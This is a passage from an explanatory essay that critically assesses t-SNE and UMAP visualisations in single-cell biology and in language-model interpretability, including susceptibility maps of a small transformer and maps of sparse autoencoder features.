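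The cell types in these tests came from clustering algorithms run on the same data. Chari and Pachter note that standard software often uses the same neighbor links for the clustering and the map, so some of the agreement between them comes from this shared input. Lause and colleagues responded by using simulated cells of known type, and t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types. This is good evidence that the maps preserve real clusters, but it doesn't test whether they also show false ones.

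Silhouette scores were much higher on the maps than in the original data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that noise dominates the original distances, so preserving them may be undesirable. Bergam and colleagues would say the maps exaggerate how separate the clusters are. Both interpretations can be correct for the same map, because t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances.

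The remaining disagreement is about whether the maps are useful for exploration. Chari and Pachter consider them counterproductive even there, while Lause and colleagues recommend them for suggesting hypotheses, provided that researchers then check each one in the full data. Lause and colleagues' position seems better supported, at least for hypotheses about which points belong together. Software can help with these checks. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents a test for unreliable maps, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a tool that shows where a map stretches distances.

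### A language model drawn as a serpent

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used UMAP in *Embryology of a Language Model* to look for structure in the small two-layer language model whose training stages had been identified using the local learning coefficient. Each dot represents a token in its context, described by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per attention head, rather than by activations.

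Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Structural Inference*. To estimate it, they change the weights with the same kind of random walk that estimates the local learning coefficient. They record how much changes in one head raise the overall loss, and how much further the loss on one token rises. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two quantities. For example, if three changes raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the token's extra loss by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the covariance is 0.013 and the susceptibility is −0.013. Damaging the head raises the loss on this token more than on most, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

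Wang and colleagues computed these numbers for 20,000 tokens from each of 13 collections of text, 260,000 in all. They used UMAP to make a three-dimensional embedding and drew it from one side, so the published picture is a two-dimensional projection of that embedding. The picture shows a long, thin body with stripes for different kinds of token, which they call the "rainbow serpent".

The serpent's length reflects real structure in the data. The first principal component of the 16 original numbers explains 95.2% of the variance and runs from one end of the serpent to the other. All 16 heads contribute to it in the same direction. If they contribute about equally, the average correlation between two heads is about 0.95, and the map mostly shows a single number per token, which is how strongly the model as a whole favors or suppresses it. Sixteen noisy copies of any one quantity would probably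 also give a long, thin map. Baker and colleagues checked one mundane candidate for that quantity, the model's loss on the token, and found very little correlation.

The stripes along the belly come from the model's induction mechanism. Between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent thickens and tokens that continue a repeated sequence move to one side. Thickness on a UMAP map is weak evidence, but the change also appears in the original data, where the second principal component's share of the variance among those tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4% over the same steps. Baker and colleagues had also found the heads responsible for induction by running PCA on each layer separately, in all four models trained from different random seeds, so the claim does not depend on UMAP.

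Wang and colleagues call one flap of dots in their UMAP plot the "spacing fin". It consists of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that follow a run of other such tokens, and the run tends to get longer toward the fin's outer edge. The fin is invisible in a plot of the first three principal components, which hold 98.4% of the variance, so whatever sets it apart seems to lie mostly in the remaining 1.6%. UMAP can make such a small difference look large as long as the difference affects which points are neighbors, so the fin's size on the page doesn't measure its importance.

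Wang and colleagues checked for artifacts by varying the neighbor setting from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000 and dismissing any pattern that didn't appear throughout. This rules out patterns that depend on one setting, but not a distortion common to all settings, like the one that makes t-SNE's impostors match at every perplexity. Their better evidence is a plot of average susceptibilities in the original 16 numbers. These averages change steadily as the number of preceding spaces goes from 1 to 80, so the model does respond differently to spaces after longer runs.

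They suggest that the model has developed structure for counting spaces, but they don't explain how it would count. A long run of spaces also makes another space easier to predict, and the susceptibilities might reflect that instead. Comparing runs of spaces with equally long runs of some other repeated token would help distinguish the two explanations.

At step 9,000 the fin appears as an island, detached from the body, and it later reattaches, first at one end and then at the other. This may reflect an event in the model's development, but that is a hypothesis at most, because gaps are among the least reliable features of a UMAP map. The island remained when the neighbor setting was changed from 45 to 125, but that range is much narrower than the one in the general check. More importantly, the fin detached in only two of the four seeds. One could test the hypothesis directly by measuring,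 at each checkpoint, how many of the fin's nearest neighbors in the original 16 dimensions belong to the body.

Wang and colleagues also describe an "astonishing degree of universality" across the seeds. The average susceptibilities for each kind of token followed similar curves in all four models, so the similarity doesn't depend on UMAP. But all four models had the same design and the same kind of training text, and the researchers studied only the first one closely.

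Several of the same researchers later stopped relying on the map. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in a model with 14 million parameters and called UMAP's role "purely illustrative". They first subtracted each token's average across heads, which removes the variation that made the serpent long. Then they linked nearest neighbors in the original space and searched for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that leave it.

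The search found 510 clusters, including one of asterisks used for multiplication and another of asterisks used to mark italics. When the researchers rebuilt the links from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters stayed distinct, with conductance well below 1, whereas random groups of tokens scored about 1. Random groups are a weak baseline, because tokens that look alike may cluster for superficial reasons. Still, anyone can check these clusters without relying on the shape of a picture.

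### Maps of autoencoder features

Researchers also use UMAP to map features, the directions that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders of several sizes on a one-layer model and used UMAP to plot features from different autoencoders on one map. A feature from a small autoencoder often appeared beside several more specific features from a larger one, a pattern they call feature splitting. The next year Adly Templeton and colleagues drew similar maps for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which features for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks appeared near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

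Each dot on these maps is a direction in activation space, and most pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. Two unit vectors with cosine $c$ are $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart, so unrelated features, with a cosine near 0, are about 1.41 apart, while clearly related ones, with a cosine of 0.3, are 1.18 apart, only 16% closer. UMAP can exaggerate that modest difference by placing related features in the same cluster and unrelated ones on opposite sides of the map. Bergam and colleagues also found t-SNE and UMAP most unstable when points are nearly equidistant, as they are here, so the arrangement of the clusters deserves little weight.

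Local claims are easier to defend because researchers can check them without a map. They can list the features with the highest cosine similarity to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, or compare the features of a small autoencoder with those of a large one. The results from random networks showed that a feature's label needs separate evidence.

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with autoencoder features without using a map. They counted a cluster as matched if a feature was unusually active on its tokens but not on those of other clusters, and 259 of the 510 clusters matched. This agreement between two very different methods is some evidence that the groups aren't artifacts of either. But the features came from a larger model, with 70 million parameters. Some matches may also be easy to get, because in seven of the twelve clusters the paper highlights, every example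 ends in the same token, and a feature that detects only that token could match.
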